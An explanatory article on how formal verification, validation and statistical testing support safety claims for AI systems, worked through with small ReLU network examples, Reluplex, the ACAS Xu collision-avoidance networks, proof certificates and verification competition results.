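# Formal verification, validation and probabilistic estimates of safety for AI systems

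## What do verification, validation and probabilistic estimates each claim?

Formal verification, validation and probabilistic estimation are three ways of arguing that an AI system is good enough to use. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation is a check that the system does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. Probabilistic estimation predicts how often the system will fail, usually from test results. The three make different claims and go wrong in different ways, though in ordinary speech people often describe them all as "we checked it and it is safe".

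The best-known short definitions of verification and validation come from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm. Verification answers the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" A hospital lift whose doors close after exactly eight seconds, as its specification requires, passes verification. If porters need twelve seconds to wheel in a bed, it fails validation, and further checking against the specification will not reveal the fault. The US National Academies trace the two words to the Latin *veritas* (truth) and *valere* (to be worth), which can help readers remember the difference.

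### The engineering definitions

Standards bodies keep Boehm's distinction but word it more formally. SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, defines verification in *Verification (glossary)* as objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, a definition taken from a joint standard of ISO, IEC and IEEE. Its *Validation (glossary)* defines validation as evidence that the system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. That wording comes from ISO 9000:2015, an edition that ISO's *Quality management* (2026) has since replaced. The evidence need not be a proof. Electropedia (2024), the IEC's online vocabulary, lists inspections, alternative calculations and document reviews as acceptable evidence for verification, though the branch called formal verification requires mathematics.

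Usage is less consistent than these definitions suggest. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines validation by intended use but adds a note that equates it with meeting the safety requirements specification. Under that note, engineers could validate a system against a specification that omits a critical hazard. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter that critiques the standard's wording, points out that this leaves engineers with no word for a system that meets its written requirements but fails to meet the need. A 2004 IEEE definition, which the US Department of Energy reproduces in its glossary entry *Validation*, covers both senses.

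Measurement scientists distinguish the terms in yet another way. In their international vocabulary, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* defines validation as verification in which the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use. The companion entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification*, includes the warning "Not every verification is a validation." The validation entry gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. The procedure stays the same, but the new use requires new evidence.

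For AI systems, the important gap is between the document and the need, so "validation" below always means a check against the need. The UK Government's *Chapter 34 verification and validation* uses the word in this sense, as a check that a project addresses the right problem and will suit its users in the intended environment. Validation also happens during development, not only at the end. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes a process in which engineers who find a new hazard while writing the system specification or building the system report it to the systems engineers, who may add a safety requirement. The requirements must then be validated again, and verification has more to cover.

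Even the people who write the standards have not settled how far this applies to AI. A draft technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) states only that some AI systems can be verified against specifications and some can be validated against users' needs. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025.

### What a neural network computes

Suppose a charity has an AI agent handle its email. The agent is a language model with software tools for looking up donor records (names, addresses and gifts) and sending replies. Above all, the charity wants the agent never to disclose one donor's record to anyone else. Its staff run the agent on 10,000 test messages, search the replies for donor data and find none. The conclusions the charity can draw from this depend partly on the kind of system it tested, and the core of this agent is a neural network.

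A neural network is a long arithmetic formula that turns one list of numbers into another. Software first encodes the input, such as an e-mail or a photograph, as numbers, which then pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, or max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, the inputs 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The inputs 0 and 3 give 0 − 3 + 1 = −2, which ReLU replaces with 0. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding. A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are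 tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. A language model uses similar operations on a much larger scale, along with some others. It computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word; software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Training sets a network's weights, which start as random numbers. A training program runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the desired one. The program uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves each weight w slightly that way by the rule w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the step size. It repeats this many times. A language model first trains on predicting the next word of existing text, and later rounds reward answers that people or other models rate highly. Training lowers the loss on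 the examples the developers supply, but no step checks what the network will do on every other input.

As a result, no line of code states the network's intended behaviour. In a conventional program, the charity's rule might read "if the requester is not the donor, refuse", and a reviewer could find that line and trace the paths that lead to it. The program that runs the agent contains generic instructions for multiplying tables of numbers, and everything particular to the agent's conduct is in a file of weights, billions of them in a large model. The charity can write "never reveal donor records" in the agent's standing instructions, but that sentence is input text, processed by the same arithmetic as an e-mail from a stranger. Training makes the agent likely to obey it, but nothing in the code enforces it. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017)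 contrast learned systems with the known programs and circuits that formal verification traditionally deals with, and ask how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects. Reading every weight in such a module would not give an engineer a definition of "human" to check it against.

### The three claims in logical form

Write f for the system, X for a set of inputs, and φ for a property, meaning one requirement that the output must satisfy. A proof then establishes:

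∀x ∈ X: φ(f(x))

In words, for every input x in X, the output f(x) has the property φ. A single exception, called a counterexample, makes the claim false, however rare it is. For the charity, X might be all e-mails of up to 2,000 characters, and φ might be "the reply contains no field from another person's record". Strictly, φ must depend on the input as well as the output, since the right to see a record depends on who is asking. And because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, x must include the random draws. Seshia and colleagues describe the same claim in terms of the verifier, the program that searches for a proof. The verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample when the answer is no. Because the verifier works on models, a proof covers the system and its environment only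 as somebody has described them.

An estimate has a different shape:

Pr over x ∼ D [φ(f(x)) fails] ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ

D is the operating distribution, meaning the mix of inputs the system receives in use and how often each occurs. ε is the upper limit that the claim places on the failure rate. δ accounts for unlucky test samples. If the charity repeatedly drew a fresh sample and recalculated the limit, the result would be too low at most a fraction δ of the time. An estimate can be true even if counterexamples exist, because it only limits how common they are.

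*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, states that these weaker, probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events and that they depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. The participants still considered them more feasible for complex systems than worst-case guarantees, because worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain at scale and also require assumptions about the environment.

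Validation is the question of whether φ, X and D match the need, and it has no formula of its own. Suppose that a journalist writes in and the agent replies, "I can't share her details, but Mrs Hall has been extraordinarily generous this year." If φ forbids only the copying of fields other than the name, the reply satisfies φ but still causes a scandal for the charity. X and D can also fail to match the need, for example if X leaves out attachments or D contains only polite people. Mathematics can help a little by exposing contradictory requirements, which no system can satisfy. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* reports a warning from the software engineer Michael Jackson that such contradictions arise easily when specialists write the requirements for separate parts. But consistent requirements may still be the wrong ones. The need also depends on the setting. Participants in the *Science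 of Safe AI* workshop observed that a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Some critics use this as an argument against proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker objects that a proof relative to a world model and a safety specification only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. This is correct, and it applies equally to estimates, since D is a kind of world model. A proof can still be useful, because it lets a charity stop arguing about what the agent does within X and spend its time on whether X is wide enough. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much effort the proof took and how much doubt remains about the model.

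### Ten thousand tests without a leak

The charity's result supports four statements of very different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

Staff ran only one version of the agent, once on each of 10,000 messages, and they found no donor data when they searched the replies.

The charity can conclude from this that the agent leaked nothing on those 10,000 messages only if the search catches every leak. A search for digits, for example, would miss a telephone number spelled out in words. A second run of the same messages could also produce different replies if the model picks its words at random.

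A claim about expected behaviour in use goes much further, and it requires D. If the messages are independent draws from the mail that the agent will receive, and the search misses nothing, standard statistics give an upper limit of about 0.03% on the leak rate, at 95% confidence. At 2,000 messages a day, that limit still allows about four leaks a week. If the staff made up the messages instead of drawing them from D, the calculation is meaningless. A stranger determined to extract an address will write things that the staff did not think of.

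The tests have not shown that leaks are impossible. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a NATO conference in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Tests amount to a proof only when the set of inputs is small enough for testers to try every one, as it might be for a ticket machine with a dozen buttons. Testers can't try every possible e-mail, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. To rule out leaks, the charity would need a proof about the network or about the software between the network and the records.

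### Indicators and targets

Few organisations state their aims as a property φ. More often they choose an indicator, which is a measured quantity, and a target, which is the level it must reach. Measurement can establish the indicator's value but not what the target should be, because that depends on a judgement about how much harm people will accept in exchange for the benefits.

The most familiar indicator is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the output is correct. A hospital might set a target of 95% for a program that reads scans. But accuracy weights all mistakes equally. If 1% of the scans show a tumour, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate and meets the target, even though it misses every tumour.

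Crashes per mile is a natural indicator for driverless cars, and human drivers' crash rate can serve as the target. *Science of Safe AI* lists a similar measure, miles driven without accident, among the empirical measures of safety. Such a figure depends heavily on which miles are counted, since easy miles in dry weather lower the crash rate. It also doesn't show how failures cluster. The workshop's participants noted that one bad driver causes less harm than a whole fleet that makes the same unsafe choice because of a shared fault.

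For chatbots, the corresponding indicator is the rate of harmful answers, meaning the share of requests that draw a reply judged harmful by a person or another model. The rate rises with a stricter judge or a tougher set of requests. A model that almost never gives dangerous advice to ordinary users may give it often to people who work hard to obtain it. The charity's leak rate is an indicator of the same type. If the target is one leak in 100,000 messages in use, a measured rate of zero in a sample of 10,000 tests falls well short of establishing it, even with perfect sampling, because that result only supports an upper limit of about 30 in 100,000.

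### Proofs about probabilities

A proof can establish a probability, so the use of probability doesn't distinguish estimates from proofs. Suppose that the charity's software releases a record only to someone who enters a six-digit code, draws each code uniformly at random, and allows three different guesses. A person who knows nothing about the code then succeeds with probability exactly 3 in 1,000,000. This probability is above zero, and it follows from the description of the system without any testing.

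The reverse case, a probabilistic estimate for a deterministic agent, is just as common. If the agent always gives the same reply to the same message, each possible message either produces a leak or does not. An estimate of the leak rate still makes sense because the messages are selected at random from D.

A proof is a deduction from a description of the system, while an estimate is an inference from a sample of its behaviour. *Science of Safe AI* accordingly names two ways to establish a probabilistic property, probabilistic verification and statistical sampling. A deduced bound does not need δ, which allows for an unlucky sample, because it does not rely on a sample. It does depend on its premises. If the charity's code generator favours some digits over others, the proof of the 3 in 1,000,000 figure is still valid, but it does not apply to the charity's machine.

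| Claim | Object | Evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Every input in X, for a described system f and a property φ | Mathematical proof | The description, X or φ leaves out something that matters |
| Probabilistic estimate | The failure rate for inputs drawn from D | A sample of results and a statistical bound | Inputs in use differ from those in the sample |
| Validation | The match between φ, X, D and the need | Trials with users, expert review, experience in use | Nobody thinks of the situation that later causes harm |

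## How is a property of a neural network proved?

A verifier proves a property of a neural network by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. This approach is convenient because a network's arithmetic translates directly into equations and inequalities, which mathematicians have had good methods for solving since the 1940s.

### From a property to a search

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

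h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1. A person can see this immediately because y is the distance between the two inputs. A verifier needs a procedure that would work equally well on a network with hundreds of units, which is too large for a person to check by inspection.

The first step is to write the property as limits on the inputs (0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1) and a limit on the output (y ≤ 1). The second is to negate the output limit, which gives y > 1. The input limits stay the same because the property makes no claim about inputs outside them. The verifier then adds the network's equations and searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If it finds some, the values of x₁ and x₂ are a counterexample, and the verifier reports "SAT", for satisfiable. If it proves that none exist, it reports "UNSAT", and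 the property holds. The inputs 1 and 0 give y = 1 exactly, so a search for y ≥ 1 instead of y > 1 would return them as a counterexample to a true property.

Most of this list is easy to handle. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains that a network without its activation functions is a set of linear formulas, which standard linear programming software can solve. Each ReLU adds an "or": either its input is at least 0 and the output equals the input, or its input is at most 0 and the output is 0. With n ReLUs, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider, and nearly all the ingenuity in the field goes into finding ways to avoid checking most of them.

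### Interval bounds

The fastest way to avoid the combinations is to calculate a range for each unit in turn. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. For x₁ − x₂, this gives a maximum of 1 − 0 = 1, and the opposite choice gives a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1. ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1], which is the range of h₁. The same calculation gives the same range for h₂. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2.

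That is true, but it does not prove y ≤ 1. The output could reach 2 only if h₁ and h₂ were both 1, which would require x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ to both equal 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they varied independently, so it allows combinations that no input produces.

As this failure shows, interval bounds on their own are sound but not complete. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Interval bounds are sound because the computed range always contains the true one, so if the computed maximum is within the limit, the real maximum is too. A complete verifier settles every property, given enough time, but running the interval calculation for longer would still give 2. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such results false alarms, in which the approximate output breaks the specification although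 the real output may not.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes this false alarm. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then h₁ = 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into at least one of these cases, so the property holds for all inputs.

Splitting also makes a verifier complete. Once the verifier has fixed every ReLU as active (output equals input) or inactive (output is 0), the remaining problem is linear, and linear programming solves it exactly. There are finitely many combinations, so the process must end with an answer. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, claim in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that its bounds always contain the true results and that on ReLU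 networks it will always reach a true or false answer "given enough time". On large networks, reaching an answer may take impractically long.

### Linear bounds

Better bounds mean fewer splits. A method called CROWN, published in 2018, replaces the fixed limits on each unit with straight lines. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The graph of max(0, z) is flat and then rises, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends:

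max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

It also never goes below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1.

In the example, let z = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. The formula gives h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. The second unit receives −z, so h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding them gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1

The z cancels, and the property follows without any split. The lines prove what the intervals could not because they include the fact that the limit on h₂ falls as the limit on h₁ rises. In a deeper network, CROWN works back from the output one layer at a time. It replaces each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its weight in the formula, until only the inputs remain. Interval arithmetic then gives the bound on the output.

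Linear bounds are not always tight enough to prove a true property. If we add a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), and let the output be w = h₁ − 2h₃, the largest value that w can take is 0.5, when x₁ − x₂ = 0.5. Interval bounds give only w ≤ 1. Linear bounds are tighter, but with h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 as before and h₃ ≥ α(z − 0.5), the best slope, α = 1/4, gives only w ≤ 0.75. A verifier that used these bounds alone could not prove that w ≤ 0.5.

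A single split, on the sign of z, completes the proof. If z ≤ 0, then h₁ and h₃ are both 0, and so is w. If z ≥ 0, then h₁ is exactly z, and choosing α = 1/2 gives w ≤ z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property. If they do not, it splits the problem in two, usually on a single ReLU, and computes new bounds for each half. It discards every piece for which the bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. If any piece yields a real counterexample, the property is false and the search ends. If the verifier discards every piece, it has proved the property.

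*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the method as alternating between bound tightening, which is meant to slow the growth of the search tree, and case splitting. If the verifier sets one ReLU in an early layer to inactive, the ranges of the units after it shrink, and some of them can then take only one sign and need no split of their own. In the second example, assuming z ≤ 0 settled h₃ as well as h₁. A poor choice of ReLU can double the work and gain little, so verifiers compete largely on how they choose which one to split next. A verifier can also halve an input's range instead of splitting a ReLU, which often works well when a network has only a few inputs.

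### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) approaches the same problem with a method based on simplex, a linear programming algorithm that keeps a trial value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may fall outside the variables' limits. Simplex repeatedly picks a variable that is out of range, moves it back and adjusts other variables to compensate. If no adjustment of the others can bring an out-of-range variable back within its limits, the problem has no solution.

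Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex", represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input z and one for its output. Simplex temporarily allows variables to be out of range and then repairs them. Reluplex also temporarily allows a ReLU's output variable to differ from max(0, z), and it repairs these pairs in the same way.

The Reluplex paper illustrates this with a network that has one input x, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output equal to their sum. Reluplex has to find whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output must equal the sum of the hidden units, so Reluplex raises the first unit's output to 0.5. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well. That input is x itself, so x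 becomes 0.5 and the second unit's input becomes −0.5. The second unit's output is still 0, as the rule requires. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and Reluplex found it without considering separate cases for whether each ReLU was active.

Some ReLUs break again after each repair. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after five attempts to fix it, a threshold chosen by experiment. It also tightens the limits on variables as it runs, and after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits often settled all the others. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex identifies the split that caused it. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth immediately without exploring their alternatives.

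Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours per query. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. All eight queries had a solution, so the comparison measured only how fast the solvers could find one. Showing that no solution exists is usually harder, and the team's main experiment tested that.

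### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern about whether it would fit in certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 neural networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to imitate the table. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and produces five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The developers used many small networks to reduce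 lookup time, and Kuper and colleagues observe that this also made each network easier to verify.

Earlier certification work included tests of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests can support an estimate of how often the advice fails, but they cannot prove that a network has no faults. An engineer could in principle check every entry in a lookup table, because the number of entries is finite, but a network also gives an answer for every combination of distances, angles and speeds between those entries. A grid with only 100 values for each of the five inputs has 10 billion points per network, and a fault could still lie between two neighbouring points. A proof covers every point in the input region, including those between grid points.

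The team wrote ten properties. Property 3 covers an intruder approaching from straight ahead. Its inputs are limited to a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, a heading almost directly opposite, and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. In that region, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. The negation is that its score is no higher than any of the other four, which gives four inequalities that must all hold. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score. Its negation is that at least one of the other four advisories has an equal or lower score. Only one of these four inequalities has to hold, so a verifier can treat them as four separate searches.

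| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 proofs | 3.5 hours |
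| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proof | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proof | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | not given |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 counterexample | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proof | 28 hours |
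| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proof | 5.5 hours |

For property 1, the 41 proofs took about 2 hours 40 minutes each on average. The four networks that timed out may or may not have the property, and finding out would take a longer search or a better method. The proofs needed about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations (a number with 91 digits) that a single network of 300 ReLUs allows in principle. The deepest chain of splits for this property averaged 47, so most of the ReLUs never needed to be split.

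For property 8, Reluplex found a counterexample, an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to imitate. The search took 11 hours and confirmed a fault that simulations had already revealed, which the team planned to fix by retraining. Simulation often finds errors with less computation, but it could not show that no counterexample existed, as Reluplex did for the properties it proved. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the specification.

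Reluplex can also prove local robustness, which means that no change below a given size to one particular input alters the output. The team tested five inputs to one of the networks. For the first input, Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. Proofs for larger regions took longer. For the fifth input, a proof for changes of up to 0.01 took 6 seconds, while one for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by encoding two copies of a network and comparing their outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and it worked only on small networks.

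All of these proofs concern the advice given at a single moment, so they do not show whether an aircraft that follows the advice over time will avoid a collision.

### How today's leading tools differ

Verifiers have changed a great deal since Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools now combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound and run on graphics processors (GPUs). The winner, α,β-CROWN, builds directly on CROWN. It improves the slopes α by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. The β part adds the assumptions made at each split to the bound calculation.

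Bound propagation is faster than simplex largely because of the hardware it can use. Simplex makes a long sequence of small adjustments, each of which depends on the one before. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, which GPUs do very quickly, and a verifier can process many branches of the search together. Each bound is looser than the exact answer from linear programming, but computing it takes so little time that the verifier can make more splits. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 queries in the ACAS Xu benchmark within the limit of 116 seconds per query, including the ones on which Reluplex had timed out.

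One of those three tools, Vibecheck, came second overall. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but an engineer who plans to rely on its proofs to fly an aircraft would want a better reason to trust its code, as they would with a verifier written by hand.

### Who checks the verifier?

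A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs and make rounding errors. Reluplex may perform millions of steps in floating-point arithmetic, which stores numbers to a fixed precision. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt their equations if it exceeded one millionth. They stated that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness. The Reluplex algorithm is sound, but the program that produced the 41 proofs may not be.

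Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on that input and looking at the output. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, there is no input to run, and in 2022 verifiers usually gave no other evidence. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to produce a proof certificate that a separate, simpler program can check.

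The certificate is a tree with the same shape as the search. Each fork records a split, and each end point, or leaf, holds a short list of multipliers. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, then some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction. The multipliers are the weights in that sum.

 Gyula Farkas published the lemma in 1902, long before anyone needed it for software.

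The certificate for y ≤ 1 in the first example would have one fork and two leaves. On the branch where x₁ ≥ x₂, the equations are y = h₁ + h₂, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0. Adding them, each with a multiplier of 1, and moving everything to one side gives

y − x₁ + x₂ = 0

By assumption y > 1, and the input limits are x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. The left-hand side is therefore greater than 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the equation cannot hold and this branch contains no counterexample. The other branch works the same way with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. A checker needs only to confirm that the two branches cover both states of the ReLUs, add up the equations and compare the result with zero. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

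Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou reported 113 as having no counterexample. Writing the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original search. The checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. Across all the queries, it rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves. cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed in under 20 seconds each that those 77 contained no counterexample. Marabou had therefore reached the right conclusions with some faulty proofs, and the certificates showed which leaves needed rechecking. The certificates did not cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies a query before the search begins, so a bug there could still have gone unnoticed.

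A certificate lets users trust the checker, a much smaller program, instead of the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's first checker was itself written in C++ with floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove their programs correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions, which a computer can add and multiply without rounding.

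The main obstacle is the size of the tree, which grows with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. The fastest tools also run on GPUs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates from them, though Ladner and colleagues list that as a longer-term goal. Even an exact certificate usually describes a network that computes with real numbers, while the network on board an aircraft rounds its results at every layer. Rounding is unlikely to matter for a property that holds by a wide margin, but it could push the actual output over the limit if the property only just holds, as y ≤ 1 does in the example.

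## Why can most learned systems not be fully verified?

Nobody has proved that a large language model meets a useful specification on every input it could receive. The five main obstacles are the computation a proof may need, the size of the networks, the small share of inputs that most proofs cover, the rounding errors of real computers, and the open-ended inputs and outputs of language models. Careful engineering can deal with most of the rounding problem. Size and coverage limit verifiers today, and for language models it is often unclear what theorem to try to prove. Theorems from mathematical logic do not show that AI can never be verified, although some writers argue that they do.

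### The worst case

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues gave a reason to think that no method can avoid this growth on every network. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given limits on the inputs and outputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a similarly fast method for solving any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

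Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is among the hardest, Katz and colleagues turned 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three terms with "or". The task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. For example:

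(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause gives 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values. If a is 1 and the others are 0, both clauses give 1 and the total is 2. If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the second clause gives 0 and the total is 1. The property "the total stays below 2" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

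Fractional inputs would break this encoding, because a = b = c = 1/3 satisfies the first clause without making any of its terms true. To exclude them, the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make this value 0 for every input. (The formula in the *Reluplex* appendix mistakenly allows x = 0.5, but the error is easy to fix and the theorem still holds.) A verifier that could decide all such properties quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

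The NP-completeness theorem is a good reason to expect verifiers to fail on some networks, but it concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be far easier to verify. If the input region is so small that every ReLU keeps the same sign, the verifier has nothing to split. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, the deepest chains of splits averaged between 21 and 55 splits for the properties that Reluplex proved. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written, not only on what it computes. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called Relusplitter that makes a network's properties harder to prove by rewriting it into an equivalent network, replacing units whose sign never changes with units whose sign can.

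### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, is the best evidence of their practical limits. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, up from the seven that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

The 94% success rate can make the problem look closer to solved than it is, because researchers propose the queries with current tools in mind and the competing teams vote on which sets of queries enter the main track. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, settled 46% of the queries.

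The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million. A large parameter count does not always make a network hard to verify, because some of the largest networks had very few inputs. One family had up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and a verifier can divide a two-dimensional input region into small pieces with fairly little computation. The largest network, VGG-16, is an image classifier from 2014. Its 18 queries tested whether small changes to a chosen image could alter the classification, but not whether the network can recognise an object such as a dog. The changes affected anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values.

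The benchmark devoted to vision transformers used far smaller networks. A vision transformer applies the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to images. The benchmark's two networks had between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, while ViT-Base, the smallest model in the paper that introduced vision transformers, has about 86 million. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, cut one network to two layers and the other to three, and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. The networks classified only about 60% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Two other benchmarks included vision transformers, but those networks had only four or five inputs.

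Transformers are hard to verify partly because of attention, the operation that relates parts of the input to each other. Attention multiplies uncertain values together, while an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. If two numbers each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can lie between 0.81 and 1.21, a range twice as wide, and the ranges keep widening through later layers.

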